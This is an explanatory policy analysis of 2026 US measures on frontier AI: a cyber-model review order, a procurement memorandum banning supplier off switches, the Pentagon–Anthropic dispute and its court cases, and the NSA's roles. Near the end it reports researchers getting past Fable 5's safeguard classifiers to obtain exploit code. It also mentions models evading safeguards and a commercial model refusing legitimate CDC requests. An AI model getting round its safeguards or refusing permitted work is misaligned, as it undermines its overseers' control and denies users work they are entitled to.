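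Trump didn't define "materially" either, or say when personnel "depend on" a system. A system that picks out missile launchers clearly counts, and a chatbot that drafts press releases for an Army base probably doesn't, but many uses fall between the two.

The clause binds agencies, so a company has no duty under it until an agency writes it into a contract. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to do this with all four of the memorandum's pillars. The firm also asks whether lending staff to the planned reserve of outside AI experts will become an unspoken condition of doing business.

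### When agencies must end a contract

Section 3(b) requires the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of other agencies with national security systems to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with section 2. The clause doesn't specify how many incidents make a pattern, or whether conduct before June 2026 counts. It gives the company no right to a warning, a hearing or an appeal.

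It is also hard to say what conduct by a company would be inconsistent with section 2, because the section consists almost entirely of instructions to agencies. Agencies must speed up adoption, adapt commercial products and test them, and a company can't itself disobey those instructions. Trump presumably meant conduct that keeps an agency from complying, such as insisting on an off switch. But section 2 also bars agencies from using AI to "embed ideological bias", so an official who thought a company's model was politically slanted could try to invoke section 3(b).

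The clause also covers contracts in which the company is only a subcontractor, and AI developers often supply the Pentagon through other firms' products. The government has no direct contract with a subcontractor, so the clause, read literally, would require it to end the main contract. A software firm could therefore lose its contract because of the model inside its product. An agency would more likely tell the firm to replace the model.

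Agencies may terminate contracts "for default or for convenience". Termination for convenience lets the government end a contract it no longer wants, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The government pays for the work done and the reasonable costs of winding up, but not for the profit the contractor expected on the remaining work. An agency can terminate for default when the contractor fails to do what it promised. The contractor may then have to cover the extra cost of a replacement, and the default counts against it in later bids.

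Suppose a company has completed $4 million of work on a $10 million contract. If the agency ends the contract for convenience, the company receives about $4 million plus its winding-up costs. If the agency ends it for default and a rival charges $8 million to finish the remaining $6 million of work, the company could owe the $2 million difference.

Acting against a presidential memorandum does not breach a company's contract, so it does not put the company in default. Until their contracts include section 2(c)'s rule, agencies will mostly have to terminate for convenience instead. They could usually do that before June 2026, so the main change is that section 3(b) now requires them to terminate.

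Agency heads may set up a process for granting waivers of up to a year where keeping the company is "necessary to responsibly steward United States national security". Examples include urgent operations, testing and sharing threat intelligence. The agency head must personally report each waiver in writing to the president's science adviser and national security adviser within 30 days. The text has no rule on renewing waivers, and it leaves agencies free to keep one company and drop another for the same conduct.

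### "Any lawful use" and the break with Anthropic

Most of the public evidence about the dispute comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The terms for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

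In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand a general rule by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

Under such a term, a supplier can't forbid any use the law allows, including some autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to Under Secretary of War Emil Michael that AI had made surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also objected that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where mistakes could be so grave. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

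Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the government would be treating a company it considers essential to national security as a danger to it.

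Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

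No agreement followed. The Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies had already begun cutting off access to Claude. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about what the designation meant for them, and the company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

Other developers kept selling to the Pentagon. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". Such a layer might now conflict with section 2(c) if OpenAI controlled it and it could block requests during a mission. A developer that accepts "any lawful use" and relies on technical safeguards could therefore have more trouble under the memorandum than one that relies on written limits.

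### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | Lin suspended the measures on 26 March | The appeals court left the designation in force on 8 April |
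| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, by 2–1, 25 September |

In the California case, the Pentagon's only analysis of the risk was a four-page memo by Michael. His main fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that once Anthropic delivers a model, the company can't see what the Pentagon asks it, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and each new version goes through independent testing before anyone uses it.

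The government then argued that a future version of Claude might have hidden flaws. But it conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin found that this distrust rested mainly on the company's public criticism. In his memo, Michael had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it fair notice. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier by lawful means.

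The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave the Pentagon much more latitude. In April it declined to suspend the designation after weighing harm to "a single private company" against interference in how the military obtains vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges at the May hearing suggested AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust might be enough to justify the designation.

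The same two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, formed the majority in September. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference, because an American company fits "any person" more easily than "adversary". The judges also disagreed about the evidence. The majority had some reason to fear sabotage, because a developer shapes a model's behaviour in training and testers can't try every request. But that is true of every developer, and Anthropic had stated its two limits openly, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do.

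### Where Anthropic stood by December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

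While both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but it can't enforce Hegseth's wider boycott. A company that makes aircraft parts could use Claude in its accounts department but not in a maintenance tool it sells to the Air Force. The Pentagon had given its offices 180 days from early March, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products. Many federal agencies were still using Claude in some form that September, according to Klare.

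The government also kept working with Anthropic on Mythos. White House officials discussed collaboration with Amodei on 17 April, and according to news reports from around that time, the NSA and NASA were starting to use the model. The NSA, which is part of the Department of War, was therefore adopting an Anthropic model while other parts of the department were removing the company's products. This weakens the claim that the company was too dangerous to deal with, although the Pentagon could reply that searching for software flaws is less sensitive than running a military operation.

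No agency seems to have publicly ended a contract under section 3(b) by early December. If one does, the California ruling suggests that a court might examine whether the government was acting as a customer or punishing the company. The government has more freedom as a customer, and customers ordinarily end contracts for convenience, so section 3(b) may give officials a safer legal route to dropping a supplier than the designation did. But the First Amendment still protects contractors from losing work because of their speech. In Lin's court, a government lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unlawful.

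### Applying the clauses

Suppose the Navy plans its supply routes with a model that runs on the vendor's servers. The vendor discovers that outsiders can trick the model into revealing secrets, and fixes the flaw overnight without telling anyone. Section 2(c) covers this if the change is "material". A small fix that doesn't change the model's answers probably isn't material, but retraining a model to correct one behaviour can alter others, so the vendor may not be able to tell whether a fix qualifies. A sensible contract would approve urgent security fixes in advance and require prompt notice of them. If the Navy ran its own copy, it would control changes, but it would keep using the flawed version until it had tested the new one.

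It is less clear whether Section 2(c) covers a refusal that comes from a model's training. If an intelligence analyst asks a model to help break into a foreign network and the model declines, the vendor hasn't switched anything off and may not know about the request. The section refers to a capability that a company "possesses", which suggests control over a system already in use. An official could argue that the vendor prevented the use in advance by training the model to refuse, but that reading would be hard to apply because it could disqualify any commercial model trained to refuse some requests.

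The agency has better remedies under the memorandum's requirements for reliability and steerability. It can reject the model in testing or ask for a version that does the work. In a similar case in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with that agency to fix the problem. A vendor that repeatedly declined to make such changes would be more exposed to section 3(b), because officials could call its refusals a pattern.

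The clearest violation is suspending a military unit's account because the unit broke the vendor's terms of use. The suspension shows that the vendor can prevent use, a power the agency should never have let it keep under section 2(c). One suspension is unlikely to count as a repeated pattern under section 3(b), though the agency could still end the contract for convenience. A vendor might also suspend an account because a hacker had stolen the unit's password. A strict ban on suspensions would leave the hacker connected until an official approved cutting off access, so contracts will need an exception for emergencies.

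Section 2(c) doesn't obviously apply to Anthropic. Its Pentagon contract ruled out two uses of its models, but the company couldn't alter the models after delivery and had no technical means of enforcing those limits. Klare and Crowell & Moring both read the memorandum as ordering agencies to drop companies that restrict how the government uses their products. Given the timing, that is probably its purpose, but the phrase "any lawful use" doesn't appear in it. That demand comes from Hegseth's January order, which binds only his department, so the CIA could arguably accept a limit that the Pentagon would reject.

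### The government's argument

Voters elect the president and Congress, who make the law and answer for how the military uses force, while a company's executives answer to its owners. If a supplier can forbid something the law permits, it sets military policy without being elected. On this view, an AI company should have no more say in how the military uses its product than a rifle maker has in where soldiers aim. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military.

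Reliability in war is an equally serious concern. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. The Pentagon would have no time to do that during a missile attack. Even without an off switch, a limit might make a commander hesitate while lawyers argued over whether an operation counted as "mass surveillance". If there were an off switch, an enemy who hacked or blackmailed the supplier could use it against American troops.

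Nguyen adds that the government depends on technology it did not design and cannot easily give up. The government has some bargaining power as a large customer, and he sees the contract terms as a way to use that power.

These arguments justify section 2(c) well, because no military could responsibly rely on a system that a supplier might turn off during a battle. They are less convincing as a reason to punish a company for proposing limits before it signs a contract, when the Pentagon can still buy from someone else.

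### The case for letting suppliers set limits

Developers often know better than their customers where a model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran operations. A company can state its product's limits, such as the maximum weight for a parachute, without making military policy. If suppliers must permit every lawful use, they have to sell their models for tasks they expect the models to get wrong, and the mistakes would harm soldiers and civilians.

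The word "lawful" may also offer less protection than it seems to. The executive branch usually decides for itself what the law allows, often in secret, and a court may not review the decision for years. A supplier's written limit is one of the few outside checks that apply immediately. The government replies that Congress should provide such checks, but this is a good answer only if Congress actually provides them.

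Buyers and sellers are also ordinarily free to choose their contracts. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and its limits had been in place throughout two years of work that its government customers praised. A customer who dislikes a seller's terms can stop buying. Critics objected less to the Pentagon doing so than to its telling other companies to do the same.

The threat to speech extends beyond Anthropic. A group of 38 people working in AI told Lin's court that the measures would chill "professional debate" among those best placed to recognise dangerous misuse. In the Washington case, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor. The docket lists more than a dozen outside briefs for Anthropic and one for the government, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute. Section 3(b) could add to the pressure because it doesn't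 exclude public statements from the "conduct" that officials may consider.

Critics also expect the military to end up with fewer suppliers. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had already seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and that some would have to re-engineer products to remove Claude. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". OpenAI's deal shows that the Pentagon can still find willing sellers, so a shortage is more likely to come later, if companies with good products decide that a disagreement with the Pentagon could lose them their other customers as well.

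## How do the order and the memorandum fit together?

Under the order, a frontier developer is the maker of a product that might help attackers, so the government asks to see the model early. Under the memorandum, the same company is a supplier, so the government wants its models quickly and on terms that keep officials in control. Neither text makes either the review or a contract a condition of the other. A company can refuse the review and still sell to the Pentagon, and taking part doesn't guarantee a contract. In practice the two processes are harder to separate, mainly because the National Security Agency (NSA) has a leading role in both and is also a customer.

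### The two texts compared

| | The order | The memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Limit the harm that cyber-capable models could do, and use them to repair software | Get the best models into military and intelligence work quickly and reliably |
| Agencies in charge | The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) | Mainly the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence, with the NSA director on several tasks |
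| What a developer gives | Up to 30 days' access before other partners, and a say in who those partners are | A working product, and any power to disable or alter it without approval |
| What a developer gets | An answer on whether its model is covered, and conditions on how the government handles it | Contracts, and help with security |
| What is voluntary | Asking for a determination, giving access and choosing partners (the NSA can assess a model without consent) | Selling to agencies, and accepting help with security |
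| What happens on refusal | The text sets no penalty | The agency can buy elsewhere, and must end contracts after a repeated pattern of conduct against the memorandum's policies |

The two documents also call for different tests. The order's benchmark measures how well a model could attack other people's computers, while the memorandum's tests measure whether a model will reliably do what an agency needs. A model that is very good at breaking into networks but succeeds only a third of the time would probably score high on the benchmark and fail a reliability test.

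The order and the memorandum share more officials than subject matter. Section 5(e) of the memorandum directs the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director to write their strategy on AI risk in coordination with the Treasury and Homeland Security. As a result, all three departments that run the order's review also work on security rules for the government's own AI.

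### One developer's path through both

Suppose a fictional company, Halden, is training a model that it wants to sell to the public and to Air Force intelligence. In January 2027 it asks the government whether the model is a covered frontier model, and the NSA director decides that it is. This decision makes the review possible but changes nothing under the memorandum, which never uses the term. An agency may buy a model whether or not it is covered, and even if nobody has assessed it. The finding might help Halden's sales, because a customer that conducts hacking operations may want a model that scored high on hacking. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but doesn't address whether they can share them with the people who buy software.

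Halden's model is now worth stealing, so in February the company accepts a security partnership. Section 4(c) of the memorandum told the secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director to develop such partnerships with "willing" companies by 3 October 2026. Through them, the government may share intelligence on threats, help vet staff, strengthen data centres and do security research that companies can't do alone. It may also run joint red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. The section compares the technical support to what defence contractors receive. NSA already offers free cybersecurity services to any company with a Pentagon contract or access to the department's non-public information. Section 4(c) has no such requirement, so Halden can get help before it sells the government anything, whether or not it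 joins the review.

The partnership makes the review easier, since Halden will have vetted staff and secure connections when it hands over the model. But the NSA could learn as much about the model from a red-team exercise as from the review, and the conditions on confidentiality and use apply to access under section 3 of the order. Section 4(c) has no such conditions and no 30-day limit, so Halden would be wise to write its own conditions into the partnership agreement.

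The review runs from 1 to 31 March. The NSA helps run it, and the NSA director also helps write the standard methods for testing AI in national security work. The results of one set of tests could sensibly count towards the other, but neither document provides for this, so Halden may have to submit the same model to the same agency twice.

On 31 March the trusted partners receive the model. The order doesn't bar a defence contractor or government agency from being a trusted partner, as long as the choice promotes "secure innovation" or the defence of critical infrastructure. Air Force intelligence might get the model this way before it has a contract. The memorandum doesn't mention trusted partners, so an agency that became one would have no instructions on how far it could use the model in real missions.

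Halden launches the model publicly on 20 April and the Air Force starts to buy it. The memorandum directs agencies to close the gap between the models the public has and those their own staff have. That gap can already be short. According to Defense One, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026, and federal customers could get it through an approved service that August. Officials could shorten the gap further by starting the paperwork during the review, when they know a model is coming. Nothing requires them to wait for the review to finish, or to check that it took place.

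The NSA also affects the sale through its encryption rules. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that these rules require new purchases for national security systems to use quantum-resistant encryption from 1 January 2027. Halden's product would have to comply regardless of the order.

The contract terms come last, including the ban on a supplier's off switch. Halden can end the government's access at any time during the review, because taking part is voluntary, but under the contract terms it may be unable to do so once troops depend on the model.

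### Refusing the review while selling to the government

Suppose Halden refuses the review but still wants the Air Force contract. Going by the memorandum's wording, the refusal shouldn't put the contract at risk. Trump signed the memorandum three days after the order, but it doesn't cite the order. Section 3(b), on ending contracts, applies to a pattern of conduct inconsistent with section 2, and section 2 doesn't mention review before release. The closest it comes is a call for "deep, proactive partnerships with industry", but that is an instruction to agencies, and section 4(c) calls only for willing partners.

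The lack of a cross-reference could be an oversight, since the White House issued the documents quickly. But a week later Trump signed NSPM-12, on the security of national security systems. It cites the memorandum so that officials will coordinate two plans for computing facilities, but it doesn't cite the order. An official who wanted to treat refusal of the review as a breach of the memorandum would have very little text to rely on.

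An agency can end a contract for convenience or choose another bidder, and Halden would find it hard to prove that its refusal to join the review was the reason. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, an analysis by the law firm McDermott, warns that dealings with the government over the review may affect a developer's competitive position and partnership opportunities. It also warns that the review could become a standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect from a responsible company. If that happened, a hospital harmed by hackers who had used Halden's model could argue in court that a careful developer would have let the government test the model first. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) raises the same concern in its subtitle, which calls the review a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications".

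How much this matters depends on how much of Halden's income is at stake. A company that earns 2% of its revenue from federal agencies can risk annoying them, but one that earns 40% probably can't. A developer might also fear losing future business or the NSA's help against foreign spies. The government had other ways to press developers in 2026 too. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to customers the administration had approved, at the administration's request.

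The government also depends on developers, though. CFR's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* notes that after designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, the Pentagon kept using Claude because it struggled to find a replacement. A developer with the best model on the market can refuse more than Halden can. So the pressure to take part is likely to be greatest on companies whose models the government could most easily do without.

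### The NSA's five roles

Most of the practical overlap between the two documents comes from one agency. The NSA now:

- helps set the threshold of cyber capability at which the order's review applies
- decides, through its director, which models have passed it
- protects developers from spies and thieves
- manages the security of the government's most sensitive systems
- uses AI itself, both to defend networks and to look for ways into foreign ones

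The NSA had this protective role before the memorandum. It set up its AI Security Center in 2023, and a year later an official told The Washington Times (2024) that it was forming a small number of partnerships with "those big frontier companies". She said the agency wanted to share what it knew about foreign governments that targeted AI, so that the companies could disrupt them. Section 4(c) gives this work a presidential mandate, adds services, and makes the centre the channel for the NSA's part in it. In September, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), so the centre is now the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was also renamed because of the September order.

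Section 4(c) names one threat, "malicious distillation attacks". Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which can be much cheaper than developing the same skills from scratch. In a joint advisory in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models over millions of requests. The companies allegedly bought subscriptions in bulk and sent requests through many routes at once, so that no single developer or cloud provider would see the whole pattern. An agency that sees attacks on several developers can spot such a pattern more easily, which is a good argument for section 4(c).

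It is unclear which developers have joined a partnership. The NSA announced none in its news releases between early September and mid-November (NSA, 2026). On 20 October, it published guidance with CISA and CAISI, the civilian testing centre, on handling incidents during model training and testing. CAISI therefore still had some part in this work, although neither June document mentions it.

### What NSPM-12 adds

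Trump signed NSPM-12 on 12 June, and its effect on the NSA is mixed. The White House text confirms the agency's director as National Manager for national security systems. If there is a substantial threat to such a system, or there is intelligence that an adversary can and intends to attack it, the director may order the head of the agency that runs it to take "any lawful action" to protect it. This includes systems that a contractor operates for the agency. The director doesn't need the consent of the Committee on National Security Systems.

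The director can also examine these systems for weaknesses. The director must first tell the agency's chief information officer but doesn't need permission. The NSA runs a centre that certifies the systems' security, and it recommends which incidents agencies must report. It also supplies the staff of the committee's permanent secretariat, though the Pentagon's chief information officer oversees them.

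NSPM-12 reduces the NSA's power in one respect. The NSA director had also issued standing directives, which apply until withdrawn. The committee had until 10 September to decide which of these to keep as its own, and the director must then withdraw the rest where appropriate. The NSA can act alone in an emergency, but it holds only one of the committee's four seats, so it needs other members' support to make lasting rules.

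Once the Air Force has installed Halden's model, these measures give the NSA power over its use there, but not over a model that Halden sells to the public. If the NSA learns that foreign hackers can take control of the installed model, its director can order the Secretary of War to disconnect it at once, even if it runs on Halden's servers. Halden may not be able to disconnect it without approval, because the memorandum bans outside control. A sensible contract would require Halden to call the NSA, whose order could supply the approval quickly.

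### Expertise and conflict of interest

The practical case for giving these jobs to one agency is strong. Judging whether a model can carry out a serious attack requires people who know what such attacks look like, and the NSA has them. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models and to deal with an unexpected crisis in encryption. That overlooks CAISI's experience of testing unreleased models, although CAISI doesn't manage the government's encryption.

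Events in late 2026 support the case. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 2 December the NSA told the owners and suppliers of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. The agency could take a private warning from developers, assess the mathematics and issue instructions for the systems most at risk. This would probably have taken longer if a separate agency had handled each step.

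The same episode shows the NSA's conflict of interest. The agency protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so a new way to attack encryption is both a danger and an opportunity for it. There is no evidence that it has exploited what the companies told it. But a developer that reports such a discovery has to trust the agency to put defence first, because neither the order nor the memorandum requires it to.

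The review creates similar conflicts. A low threshold would bring more models to the NSA, whose deputy director has said the agency wants access to all of them. Early release to trusted partners helps banks and software makers fix flaws that the agency might be using abroad. And if the agency hopes to buy a model, it may be reluctant to annoy the developer with a finding that complicates the launch. Because these incentives conflict, it is hard to predict which way the NSA would lean. Outsiders would have trouble finding out, because both the benchmark and the threshold are secret.

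Developers may also tell the NSA less than they would tell a civilian tester. Under a security partnership, Halden would ideally admit that a disgruntled engineer could have copied its model. It might hesitate if the same agency was judging the model and advising customers on whether to trust it. The NSA's role could also hurt foreign sales. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues that very few foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI for their use. Although the NSA's determination doesn't certify that a model is safe, a foreign ministry might reasonably wonder what else an American spy agency had done with the model during its 30 days.

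The director's duty to consult other officials gives some protection against a badly chosen threshold, but it doesn't cover what the NSA does with a model once it has one. Published results from a civilian tester would be a partial check, but there were signs in June that publication might stop. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) to two White House officials cited reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

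On balance, the NSA's expertise is a good reason to have it build the benchmark and run the tests. It is a weaker reason to let the agency's director decide alone which models are covered, and it doesn't justify leaving the use of those models unregulated. The government could keep most of the benefit of that expertise by assigning separate staff to test the models and to use them, and by having someone who doesn't run an intelligence agency make the final decision about which models are covered.

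### Could early access become early use?

The order does not state a purpose for the government's access to a model under review. Section 2(a) of the memorandum directs national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available" to their staff "without delay". An official who reads both might conclude that once the NSA has a model for review, any further wait before staff can use it is the kind of delay Trump wants to end.

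There are good objections to that reading. The memorandum directs agencies to get models through partnerships with industry, which suggests agreed terms. The same section also requires rigorous testing, so an agency that rushed an untested model into a mission would be ignoring that requirement. And the framework would reportedly let only a few employees use a model, in a secure setting. That would allow a small team of hackers to use it, but it doesn't fit with making the model broadly available.

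The conditions on use should settle the question, but they are in the framework, which the White House had still not released as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A company that took part would presumably know what it had agreed to, but its customers and Congress might not.

The NSA wants to use such models operationally. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* summarises a June Financial Times report that the agency was using Mythos for offensive work and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers there to adapt it. Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) cautions that the use of Mythos in offensive missions was unconfirmed. Either way, the NSA arranged this directly with Anthropic before the framework existed, so it isn't an example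 of a review being used for another purpose. It suggests the agency can get such help by asking, which gives it less reason to misuse the review. That wouldn't apply to a developer that refused to help with offensive work.

The line between testing and use is also hard to draw. Suppose on day 10 of the review, NSA staff ask Halden's model to find flaws in a type of router that Chinese ministries use. This is both a fair test of the model's skill and the first step of a spying operation. On day 30 the agency gives up its access but still knows about the flaws. The order has no rule on whether the agency must report them to the manufacturer. As conditions of taking part, a developer could ask for a reporting rule and a promise to test only on sealed systems. It has the most bargaining power before it hands over the model.

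The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that a human would always have to "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. That is reassuring about surveillance of Americans, but it doesn't help Halden much, because hacking a foreign ministry can be legal for the NSA even if the company never agreed to it.

### A turn to caution or a push for speed?

Commentators disagree about whether the measures favor caution or speed. Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association's magazine, sees "a more cautious, custodial stance" after the hands-off policy of 2025, citing the review and the memorandum's testing requirements, ban on unlawful surveillance and threat to end contracts. He attributes the change to Mythos, to AI models that had got around their safeguards and to the dispute with Anthropic. Small Wars Journal, which looks only at the memorandum, describes a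 shift "from cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". EPIC, a privacy group, also reads the memorandum as an effort to speed up deployment.

Klare and Small Wars Journal disagree partly because they use different baselines. Klare compares the documents with Trump's earlier orders, which contained little about safeguards. Small Wars Journal compares the memorandum with Biden's policy, which contained more safeguards. Both can be right, since Trump could be more cautious than he was in 2025 and still set fewer limits on military AI than Biden did.

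But Klare's evidence is uneven. He calls the review "independent", though the NSA is a likely customer for the models it judges, and developers don't have to fix the problems it finds. The power to end contracts restrains companies and will probably let the military use AI more freely. The testing requirements are better evidence, though even they are partly a way to speed adoption, because commanders won't rely on a system that keeps failing.

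The Center for Cybersecurity Policy more usefully describes the order as a way to govern AI through cybersecurity, national security and procurement rather than a regulatory regime. That description also fits the memorandum. Under both documents, the government gets the strongest models early, on terms it finds acceptable, and tries to keep them from adversaries. This approach is much more cautious about what hackers and foreign states might do with AI than about what the American government might do with it.

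The hacking skill that makes Halden's model risky enough for review also makes it more attractive to the NSA and the Air Force. Neither document requires agencies to finish the review before they use such a model, as a policy that put caution first would.

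## Has the review been voluntary in practice?

The order does not let officials force a developer to submit a model. But in June 2026, before the agencies had designed the review, the government used a different law to take two Anthropic models off the market. It also asked OpenAI to limit a launch to customers approved by officials, and pressed Meta to sign a testing agreement. Only the action against Anthropic was legally binding, though it probably made the other requests harder to refuse.

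| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 to 30 June | Late June to 9 July | Reported on 23 June |
| Legal basis | Export control law | None cited | None cited |
| What the government wanted | No foreign national to have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 to go only to approved customers at first | An agreement to let CAISI test its models |
| Response | Shut off both models for everyone, then strengthened its safeguards | Complied, but opposed making this the normal process | Negotiated, and said it hoped to sign soon |
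| Outcome | Commerce lifted the controls | Public release about two weeks after the limited launch | Joined the White House meeting on the framework in August |

None of these was a review under section 3, because the framework did not exist until August.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and passed requests about cybersecurity or biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to chosen members of Project Glasswing. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

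Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

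The administration says it tried persuasion first. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays an account from David Sacks, by then out of government, that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and the company refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In its statement that evening, Anthropic didn't mention an earlier request. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

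The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If so, denying foreigners access to Fable 5 would not have kept that code from anyone in China.

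Anthropic also explained why a successful bypass of Fable 5's safeguards need not be serious. The safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and block dangerous ones. As a safety margin, the company had set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. A user who got past the classifiers might therefore get help only with routine defensive work, which Anthropic said had happened at Amazon. It distinguished such cases from a "universal jailbreak", which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour and which no tester had found.

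Anthropic had an interest in calling the bypass minor, and the government may have had other reasons to worry. Tech Policy Press cites reporting that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That reporting relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government never raised the issue with it.

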